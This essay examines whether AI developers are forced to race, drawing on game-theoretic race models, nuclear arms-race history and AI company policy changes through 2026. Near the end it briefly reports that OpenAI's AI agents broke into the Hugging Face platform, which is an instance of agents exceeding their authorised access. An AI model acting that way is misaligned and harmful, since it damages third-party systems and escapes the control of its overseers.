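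Under this formula, risk rises with both the number of teams and the enmity between them. With μ = 1 and the highest enmity, the risk is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If enmity falls by half, the risk drops to 60 percent with five teams and to zero with two. Merging teams or building trust between them therefore reduces the risk.

Surprisingly, the risk can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. For two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if everyone knows everything. A team that knows it is weak reduces safety precautions to compensate. When all capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind has to do the same to stay ahead.

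The ranking can change, however. With μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 50 percent with no information, 78 percent with private information and 67 percent with public information, so it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when capabilities are private and skill matters greatly. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 1.3 percent with five teams, compared with 3 percent with two. Only weak teams reduce their safety precautions here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

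Every team in the model has to build, so the model can show how carelessly teams race but not whether they are forced to race. Its rule for choosing the winner is also harsh, because even the smallest lead in score guarantees victory. Teams are therefore strongly tempted to cut safety a little.

### Luck, laggards and safer technology

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxed that rule. In its model of two competing states, the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. The leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where d is its lead, m is the race's "decisiveness", and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 98 percent of the time if m is 20.

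Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive, because sacrificing a little safety then raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines when information helps. States compete less if they learn they are far apart, but drastically reduce safety to win if they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is less risky than private information except when decisiveness is high. The warning in *Racing to the Precipice* about knowing too much therefore applies mainly to races that a tiny lead can decide. Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is, but a small lead may decide very little if rivals can copy a leading model within months.

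In both models, the parties choose once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states decide in every period whether to use a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. Their knowledge grows partly by chance, so the laggard may catch up. A state that uses the technology can choose between a safer version and a more powerful one, which raises both its chance of winning the race and the risk of a disaster.

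In this model, the most dangerous state is often one that is slightly behind and badly wants to win, because it may be able to win only by cutting corners on safety. A state that is far behind has little to gain from doing so, and two states that are level both have a fair chance without taking extreme risks. Helping the slightly weaker state catch up lowers the risk to everyone if enmity is high, but a gap is safer if enmity is moderate or if the laggard is too weak to win even by cutting corners. Stafford and colleagues expect, for example, that Britain would not sacrifice safety to catch up with a new American weapon, but that Russia might.

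They also found that safer technology can increase the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state can use a cautious version of a technology with a 2 percent risk of disaster or a powerful version with a 20 percent risk, and that it chooses the cautious one. Researchers then halve the risk of the powerful version. If 10 percent is low enough for the state to switch, the risk of disaster rises from 2 percent to 10 percent. Further improvements would eventually bring it back down. So safety research can't fully substitute for changing what the racers want or are allowed to do.

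### How fast to go

AI developers can also choose any speed between stopping and racing, and can change it when a rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that do this while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. The firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits forever, but only if the more capable firm goes beyond what safety research can handle.

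Fudenberg and Koh compared two patterns of behavior. In one, both firms always develop at top speed. In the other, they pace themselves so that capabilities keep level with safety, and a firm that is ahead may wait for its rival to catch up. A pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm would gain by departing from it. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, and the firms earn more by pacing, but neither can bring about pacing by slowing down alone if the other is determined to race.

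When the hazard (the rate at which disasters strike) is the same at every point beyond the safe limit, the boundaries depend on three other quantities: α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit; β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit; and g, the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Pacing becomes possible when the hazard reaches (1 − g)(α − β), and racing stops being an equilibrium above (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by keeping level with it.

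Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If capabilities are already far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader keeps racing, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth while its existing systems stayed dangerous. Firms that put off pacing until the danger is obvious may therefore no longer have a reason to pace.

Secrecy makes restraint harder when the risk is in the middle range. Suppose that firms can hide a new model for six months and that safety research moves at half their top speed. A firm that secretly races for those six months gains a lead worth three months of top-speed work before its rival can react. If the delay is long enough, firms benefit from cheating. Knowledge about rivals helps in this model because firms learn that a rival has cheated while they can still respond. It usually hurts in *Racing to the Precipice*, an older model in which teams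 learn who is ahead and then make a single choice.

Gan (2026) tried to quantify the effect of competition in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three laboratories during the period between AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the probability falls to about 4 percent. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway, and the risk falls much less.

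Gan took the inputs of 18 months and 75 percent from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He then adjusted how strongly speed affects a laboratory's chance of the prize until racing laboratories chose that pace. The model's outputs are the 69 months and the 4 percent, which depend on further assumptions, including that the danger ends when the period does. Gan calls the calibration illustrative. He also reports that no strength of competition makes laboratories choose the assumed pace if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent.

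His more useful result is that the laboratories hurry mainly because they are competing for the prize. Each discounts the future by 0.25 percent a month and counts only its own third of the danger its speed creates. If these were its only reasons to hurry, it would accept a month's delay that lowered the total danger by more than 0.75 percentage points (of hazard summed over the whole period, which is not quite the same as probability). At racing speed, another month's delay would lower it by 8.3 points, so the contest for the prize must account for the rest of the pressure. A policy that made first place less valuable could therefore slow the race even if the laboratories still ignored the danger they impose on others.

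### What the models leave out

In the worked example, the developers meet only once. If they faced the choice at q = 0.1 repeatedly, each could threaten to race in every later round if the other raced once. If each round is a separate contest that even a disaster doesn't end, a developer that breaks restraint gets 80 once and 39.5 in every later round, instead of 70 every time. Holding back is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 10/40.5, or about 25 percent. But the threat fails if the first winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, because nobody can then punish it. Repeated play therefore makes restraint easier in a long commercial rivalry than in a race for a permanent lead.

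People may also play differently from the rational players in a model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of the game ending after each further round. Players became more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and also responded to what their rivals had done. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a version for language models in which a safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, but each unsafe choice raised that player's own risk of a setback. The models followed more extreme strategies than people did.

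The result for human players fits the frustrated laggard described by Stafford and colleagues. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because the setback in this game affects only the leading player, not everybody. The players were also not running companies or governments, where a decision to race passes through boards, investors, ministries and armed forces.

Most models treat each company or state as one person with one set of aims, though a government's safety agency may disagree with its military. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. In the worked example, such a group could get a restrained country to race by persuading its leaders that the rival is less than 78 percent likely to hold back,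 even if the payoffs stayed the same.

Companies and states also race at the same time, but researchers usually model the two races separately. A government could end a prisoner's dilemma among its own companies with a large enough fine, but it may refuse because it is racing another government. Its companies' speed then looks like a national necessity, although the two governments might be in an assurance game that they could settle. Conversely, a company that hurries to beat a domestic competitor may convince a foreign government that the whole country is racing.

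The most serious omission may be disagreement about the size of the risk. Suppose one developer believes q is 0.1 and the other believes it is 0.2. The first thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and races. The second would prefer to hold back if its rival did, but it knows what the first believes and expects it to race, so it races too, because a payoff of 24 is better than −12. Evidence that convinced the first developer the risk was higher would therefore do more good than any promise by the second to hold back.

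A race can happen even when no developer wants to beat the others. Rendall and colleagues warn that developers trying to act responsibly will still disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may determine the outcome. If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and politicians can interpret the same uncertainty differently even within one government, and that what one side considers reasonable hedging may look like aggression to the other.

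Formal models of a race support only limited conclusions because a modeler has to choose the payoffs and risks before calculating anything. Different reasonable choices lead to a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game, a game of chicken or no conflict at all. An executive or official who says that game theory forces a race has already assumed particular payoffs and risks, and should give evidence for them.

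## Were earlier arms races forced?

Nuclear weapons offer the best historical test of P2 (some rival will build it whatever we do) and P4 (nobody could check and enforce an agreement in time). Officials made definite predictions about their rivals, and historians can now compare many of those predictions with the rivals' records.

In *An Introduction to Strategic Studies* (1987), the British scholar Barry Buzan set out three models of why states build up arms. In the action-reaction model, a state arms because a rival has armed or might. In the domestic structure model, the pressure comes from inside the country, where arms companies want orders, military services compete for budgets, and politicians want votes. In the third model, which Buzan called the technological imperative, science and industry keep advancing, so laboratories keep improving weapons whatever any particular rival does.

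Analysts had doubted for some time that the action-reaction model adequately explained arms races. According to War on the Rocks, worry that the model had led to badly flawed American policy prompted three studies during the Cold War, including a classified one at the research organization RAND.

We can tell the models apart when a rival drops out. A state that was only reacting to its rival should slow down, while one pushed by laboratories or domestic interests should carry on. Germany's withdrawal from the race for the atomic bomb in 1942 is one such case.

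### The German bomb

Scientists who had fled Europe, among them Leo Szilard, pressed for an American bomb because they feared a German one. Uranium fission had been discovered in Germany, and many people thought the Germans might be as much as two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In June 1942 the American physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about the German program and assumed the Germans were as capable as his own side. His warning also helped him argue for faster work.

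That same month, Germany decided against a crash program. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and the country needed the workers and materials elsewhere. Its physicists went on with small-scale reactor research, but the Americans were now racing a rival that had stopped trying to build a bomb. Germany stopped partly because its physicists thought it extremely unlikely that anyone, including the Americans, would succeed. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) recounts that when captured German scientists heard about Hiroshima in 1945, Werner Heisenberg suggested that some "dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities.

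The Allies learned only slowly that Germany was not close to having a bomb. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German program was making no real progress, because Heisenberg's movements were too easy to follow and there was no sign of the factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while reports of German uranium stocks remained unexplained. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that they were "probably in a race". By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the advancing armies and searched German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not get one in a reasonable time. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring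 of 1945.

The project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos once the German threat had gone. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, he recalls Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of the year Rotblat saw no reason to stay, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

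Rotblat also asked why his colleagues had stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether the calculations were right, which is close to what Oppenheimer meant by "technically sweet". Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. This is one man's memory of private conversations forty years earlier, but it fits the timing of the project better than fear of Germany does.

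The government was still at war with Japan and was already thinking about the Soviet Union, so it had reasons to continue that had nothing to do with scientific curiosity. The laboratory therefore wasn't necessarily running itself. But the episode does show that a race can outlast the belief that started it. P2 was false of Germany from the middle of 1942. Nobody in Washington could have known that then, but by 1944 officials had good evidence of it, which made little difference to what they did.

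### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years, but most officials had forgotten the forecast or never heard it, and were shocked. Within weeks, a few physicists, including Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, were campaigning with allies in Washington for a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", that might be a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb.

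The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee (1949) for advice on the hydrogen bomb, and all eight members at the meeting, including Oppenheimer, the chair, opposed an all-out effort to build it. They gave a determined program a better than even chance of success within five years. But they objected that the bomb's explosive power had no upper limit, so it would be useful mainly for destroying cities and might become an instrument of genocide.

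Six of the members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They answered the objection that the Russians might build it by arguing that an American program would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union ever used a Super, the United States could respond adequately with its large stock of atomic bombs. They were willing to grant P2 of the competition argument but denied P3, that falling behind would be worse than the added danger.

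The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed instead to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. Nobody could be confident of a design without exploding it, and other countries would probably detect the explosion from a distance, as the United States had just detected the Soviet test. The pledge would therefore need no inspectors on Soviet soil. This directly challenged P4.

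The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the bomb, and that American restraint would not prevent this. On January 31, 1950, President Harry Truman met his three advisers on the question for seven minutes. When he asked whether the Russians could do it, the advisers nodded, and he said, "we have no choice." McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to two later presidents, reconstructed the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He thought Truman chose correctly between the options he had, building the bomb or renouncing it unilaterally. But nobody had shown Truman Fermi and Rabi's idea as a third option. The debate was secret, the committee did not lobby, and the officials who prepared the papers kept to their own departments' concerns.

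"Can the Russians do it?" is a question about P1, the premise that several parties can build the technology. Truman's conclusion also depended on the other three premises, which he didn't test in those seven minutes.

There is no sign that the Soviet Union would have waited. German Goncharov, a Russian weapons physicist, records in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* that the Soviet government ordered work on a hydrogen bomb on June 10, 1948, more than a year and a half before Truman's decision. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who devised the first Soviet design, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or stupidity.

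Yet the Soviet program was hardly independent of the American one. The 1948 order came after the spy Klaus Fuchs delivered American design studies, which Soviet leaders took as a sign that the United States might soon make major advances. Goncharov reports in *The Race Accelerates* that within four days of Truman's directive, a Soviet committee discussed how to speed up the work. A government resolution in February 1950 called for a one-megaton bomb. After the first large American explosion in 1952, the head of the Soviet program told his scientists to "marshal every effort". Another American test in March 1954 showed them that an efficient design existed and that they did not yet have it, and they found the missing principle within about two months.

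Some of them had begun looking for such a design earlier in 1952, before that first large American explosion, so they would probably have found it eventually. How much the American tests helped is disputed. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the tests gave other countries essential information for copying the bomb, since fallout carries traces of a weapon's design. Goncharov gives more weight to knowing that someone had made the bomb work.

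Even the result of the race depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. Physics Today calls it "a rough tie". The United States tested a 10-megaton device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some thermonuclear fuel the following August, but it yielded only 400 kilotons. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) compares similar designs and puts the gap at three years.

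The physicist Herbert York, a former director of one of the two American weapons laboratories, worked out what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had gone ahead anyway. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* he assumes that the United States would have started its own crash program after detecting the Soviet test of August 1953.

| Case | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
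|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the most probable alternative, the Soviet program is slower because it lacks the stimulus of the American tests. In the worst alternative, it loses no time, and the United States finishes at most about five months behind. York argues that this lag would have mattered little, because turning a prototype into a large stock of weapons takes years and the United States had more factories. The United States would also have had the 500-kiloton fission bomb it tested in 1952.

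York's reconstruction is the best evidence in the nuclear record that a country could safely wait. It assumes that the United States would have kept up its other nuclear work and reacted quickly in 1953. Bundy found it convincing on technical grounds but not political ones, because a president who had renounced the bomb and then watched the Soviet Union test one would have suffered terribly. P3 may therefore have been true of Truman's presidency but not of the United States.

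### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket built to carry a warhead to the United States. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. An American intelligence estimate of August 1958 judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his presidential campaign.

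Satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union did not have the lead in missiles that Americans had feared. An estimate from September 1961 put the number of Soviet launchers between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably lower. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at RAND, later said the Soviet Union had four missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about forty.

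The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a number the Kennedy administration settled on after it knew that the missile gap did not exist. A state that was only reacting to its rival would have cut its plans. But the Air Force had wanted many more missiles, and Congress would have punished a president who asked for few. Buzan's domestic structure model fits this decision best. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force, and had more than 1,500 missiles by 1972. Its leaders had other reasons to do so, including their retreat over Cuba in 1962, but the large American force can't have made them feel safer.

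### How often were the fears wrong?

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl draw a general warning from the German bomb and the missile gap in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). They argue that twice within twenty years, some of the ablest people in the United States believed they were in a desperate race, rushed to build weapons when they did not need to, and regretted it. Both efforts led to dangerous weapons sooner. Without the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union would have had no secrets to steal and would have taken longer to build its own bomb.

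They write that the scientists of 1942, with so little intelligence to go on, "were surely right" to sprint. This concedes a lot to the competition argument, which is about what people should do before they know what their rivals are doing. Suppose that facing a German bomb without having one would have been twenty times as bad as racing needlessly, and that racing would have removed the danger. Racing was then worthwhile if the chance of a German bomb was above 5 percent. In 1942 nobody could have put the chance below that. By the end of 1944 the scientists could, and by the same calculation racing was no longer worthwhile, unless they wanted the bomb for something else.

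Two false alarms also don't show how often such fears are wrong. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, cites the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who argued in the 1970s that the United States had not instigated the arms race. Wohlstetter found that American forecasts in the 1960s, after the embarrassment of the missile gap, repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. Trachtenberg is a former Pentagon official with his own view of how much the United States should arm, but the forecasts were too low. Fear of a Soviet atomic bomb was also justified. Fear of Soviet biological weapons would have been too, but Western governments took those weapons seriously only after a defector described them.

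So states have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals, and we can't predict from past mistakes which kind the next one will be. It matters more whether anyone checks the estimates. Belfield and Ruhl want more intelligence and a sober reading of it. In the missile case, the Army and Navy had doubted the Air Force's figures, but officials sidelined them.

### Who made missiles accurate?

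Some insiders thought that scientists, more than rivals, drove the arms race. Solly Zuckerman, for years the British government's chief scientific adviser, wrote that new nuclear weapons began when the man in the laboratory thought of an improvement, and that the military need came afterward. The campaign for the hydrogen bomb fits his description fairly well, since physicists were among the first to ask for it.

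Missile accuracy looks like an even better case. An early Minuteman missile would typically have landed within about two kilometers of its target, while the MX missile of 1986 could land within about a hundred meters. The steady improvement resembles a law of technology, with engineers refining gyroscopes because they could.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed many missile guidance engineers for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) and concluded that accuracy improved where powerful customers wanted it, not as a natural course of the technology. The US Air Force wanted to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, which required very precise hits. The Navy's first submarine missiles were meant for retaliation against cities, so the Navy put other qualities ahead of precision. Airlines used guidance systems of the same family, but once these were accurate enough to get an aircraft across an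 ocean, the makers concentrated on reliability and cost, and accuracy leveled off.

In MacKenzie's account, guidance engineers in the laboratories promoted accuracy, found officers who would fund it and helped persuade them that they needed it. But the engineers could have lost those arguments. He thought that a technological trend was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people who expect an improvement to continue invest in it, and their investment keeps it going.

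His argument is stronger against Buzan's technological imperative than against action and reaction. Although an organization chose accuracy, its rival couldn't necessarily ignore that choice. Once American missiles could hit Soviet silos, Soviet planners had to think about protecting their own force, whatever politics had produced the American missiles.

### Limits that rivals accepted

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit some powerful weapons despite their mutual suspicion, which we would not expect if P4 held for all such weapons. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in 1961 that even enemies share an interest in making war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) explains that they thought rivals could pursue these aims through informal measures as well as treaties.

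In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect such explosions from outside the others' territory, as Fermi and Rabi had counted on fourteen years earlier. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets would allow no more than three, so the treaty left out underground tests, and both countries went on to carry out hundreds. The treaty removed most of the fallout but did little to slow the design of new weapons.

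The missile-defense treaty of 1972 went further, because it stopped a race that had already begun. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared that it would need more missiles if the other could shoot them down. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and in 1974 the two countries agreed to cut this to one site. Each checked the other's compliance by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

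The Soviet Union did cheat, by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not permit one. American satellites spotted it in 1983, years before it could have been useful. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down. P4 is about whether anyone could catch a violation in time, and in this case the United States did, with no inspector in the Soviet Union.

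These successes were limited to things the rivals could see and could do without. Both sides already had enough weapons to destroy each other, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by cheating a little, and the missile defenses of the time did not work well. Nobody offered a pledge in 1949, when one might have kept a whole class of weapon from existing.

### What carries over to AI

Some of the nuclear experience applies easily to AI. An AI developer that guesses a rival's progress from its own, as Compton did, can frighten itself. A developer that releases an impressive model tells its rivals that something works, knowledge that helped Soviet physicists a great deal in 1954. Rivals may also bluff, and a company can do so with just a good demonstration, whereas Khrushchev needed a real rocket to make his boast believable. Belfield and Ruhl cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns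 that advances in AI are fairly easy to fake and that other countries might then spend heavily to match an ability that nobody has.

The differences mostly make restraint harder. Governments owned the nuclear programs, so Truman could have stopped the American one with an order. Private companies develop most frontier AI, and they have investors to satisfy and products to sell. The advisory committee could tell Truman that the hydrogen bomb had no known civilian use, but AI has known civilian uses. Private ownership makes restraint easier in one respect, because a government can regulate companies at home and their engineers can resign, explain why in public and work elsewhere. When Rotblat resigned, officials forbade him even to discuss his reasons with his colleagues.

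The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that a trained AI model can be copied. The Soviet Union had excellent spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four years to catch up, because a design is useless without uranium, reactors and factories. A thief who copies a trained model has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. York's reassurance that a late start does little harm, because production takes years, therefore applies to AI only to the extent that chips are scarce. The risk of theft also weakens the case for racing, because a lead is worth less if a rival can steal it.

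The agreements of 1963 and 1972 worked because explosions, radars and missile silos are hard to hide. Advanced chip factories and large data centers are also hard to hide, so an agreement could count them. But satellites can photograph little of what else goes into a model, such as training methods, data and the skill of a few hundred researchers. Developers can also test a model indoors, without releasing anything detectable like fallout.

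Alongside the missile-defense treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to freeze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could count. They set no limit on warheads, and both kept adding them. The United States was already fitting three to each of its newest Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later put as many as ten on its largest. A limit on chips alone would likewise let AI developers keep advancing, because better training methods get more capability out of each chip.

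## Do AI companies have to keep pace with each other?

A company that loses a race loses customers, staff and money, but it can sometimes win them back. P3, the premise that falling behind is worse than the danger of hurrying, is therefore easier to check for AI companies than for countries. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held something back while their rivals were free to go on, and some of their resulting losses are public.

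### Money, staff and a short lead

The largest technology companies together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure. Much of the money goes to data centers and chips, which lose value whether or not anyone uses them. A data center that costs $50 billion and lasts five years loses about $1.2 billion of its value in six weeks.

However, a developer that puts off training a new model can use its chips during those weeks to run the models it already sells. OpenAI had plenty of demand for its existing models in September. It was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 version of ChatGPT, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

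Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic, in the leaked prospectus for its share offering, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who buy at these valuations are betting on years of growth, and many would sell if they thought the company was losing its lead.

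Employees can leave even faster. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Employees can also overrule a company's board. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within a week. The board had complained about his candor, not his speed, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to slow development. But such a board would have to worry about the same threat. Some employees favor restraint, however. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement about competitive pressure, now has 1,386 signatures.

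All this money buys a short lead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He took each open-weight model's score on a common index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grew by one day each day after that. Several earlier open-weight models came out roughly two to six months behind.

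Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar gap of about four months. Both estimates cover only released models, so a company with a better unreleased model is further ahead than they suggest.

A rival three months behind matters more if it is cheap. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that two Chinese open-weight models could do many of the coding tasks that had lifted Anthropic's sales to an annual rate of more than $65 billion. If customers decide that a slightly older model is good enough, the leaders will have to cut their prices, which would hurt their profits badly.

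### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that a race in the last stage of AGI development might leave no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a project with good values and a concern for safety came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

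Under the competition argument, OpenAI should hurry when a rival gets close, but its charter called for helping the rival instead. OpenAI kept the right to decide which rivals deserved its help, however, and eight years later it was still competing with all of them. In November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

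OpenAI moved closer to the competition argument in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy on models that could cause severe harm. The company wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

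Once one company has released a system that helps people make weapons, a second company's release usually adds less danger than the first did. But if several companies reason this way, and each stays just slightly more careful than its least careful rival, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. If it loosens its safeguards, the others can loosen theirs too and still be more careful than it is.

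Anthropic had written a similar exception into its own policy in 2024. In February 2026 it went further and dropped the commitment in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if a model's abilities outran the safeguards it had ready. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone while competitors raced ahead.

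The stated reason is P2 and P3 almost word for word, though it may not be the only one. A promise to stop training is also awkward for a company that needs investors. Anthropic said it would still delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The first condition is reasonable for a single company, since a leader has time to spare. But if two companies each believe the other is ahead, both would continue development.

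### Companies that let others go first

Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022. It used the model for safety research and did not release it, as it explained the following year in *Core Views on AI Safety*. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and gained an enormous audience within weeks. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 and said that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed by then.

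Anthropic probably lost the chance to be first with the public by holding Claude back for most of a year, and the delay postponed the rush into chatbots by some months at most. By the end of 2026, Anthropic still had one of the largest AI businesses in the world and, on the index that Raschka used, the best publicly available model, so coming second in 2022 did not leave it permanently behind. But the market was young in 2022, and a year's delay would matter more now that models improve faster.

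Siegler (2026) recounts in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Google developed the technology behind today's chatbots but lost its lead when ChatGPT caught it unprepared. Google recovered, reached the front by some measures, and then fell behind again. It could withstand these setbacks because it makes most of its money from advertising.

The heads of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are content for others to lead at the frontier. Siegler points out that this is easy for them to say, because both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic and profit if either one wins. Both are also still building their own models. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind by Raschka's measure when it was released on December 1. Amazon evidently thinks a model can be worth selling or giving away even when it is half a year behind the best.

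Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's too. The case is useful because Anthropic did not choose the timing, whereas companies that hold back voluntarily tend to do so when they have little to lose. Anthropic lost sales of its best models during that time but was leading again within six months. However, its main rival was also restricted, so no competitor had a clear opportunity to take its customers.

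### OpenAI's pauses

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said that it was slowing down its AI training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited as background an incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

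The pause delayed Astra only briefly. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did reach the Critical level, meaning it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI launched it that month with stronger safeguards.

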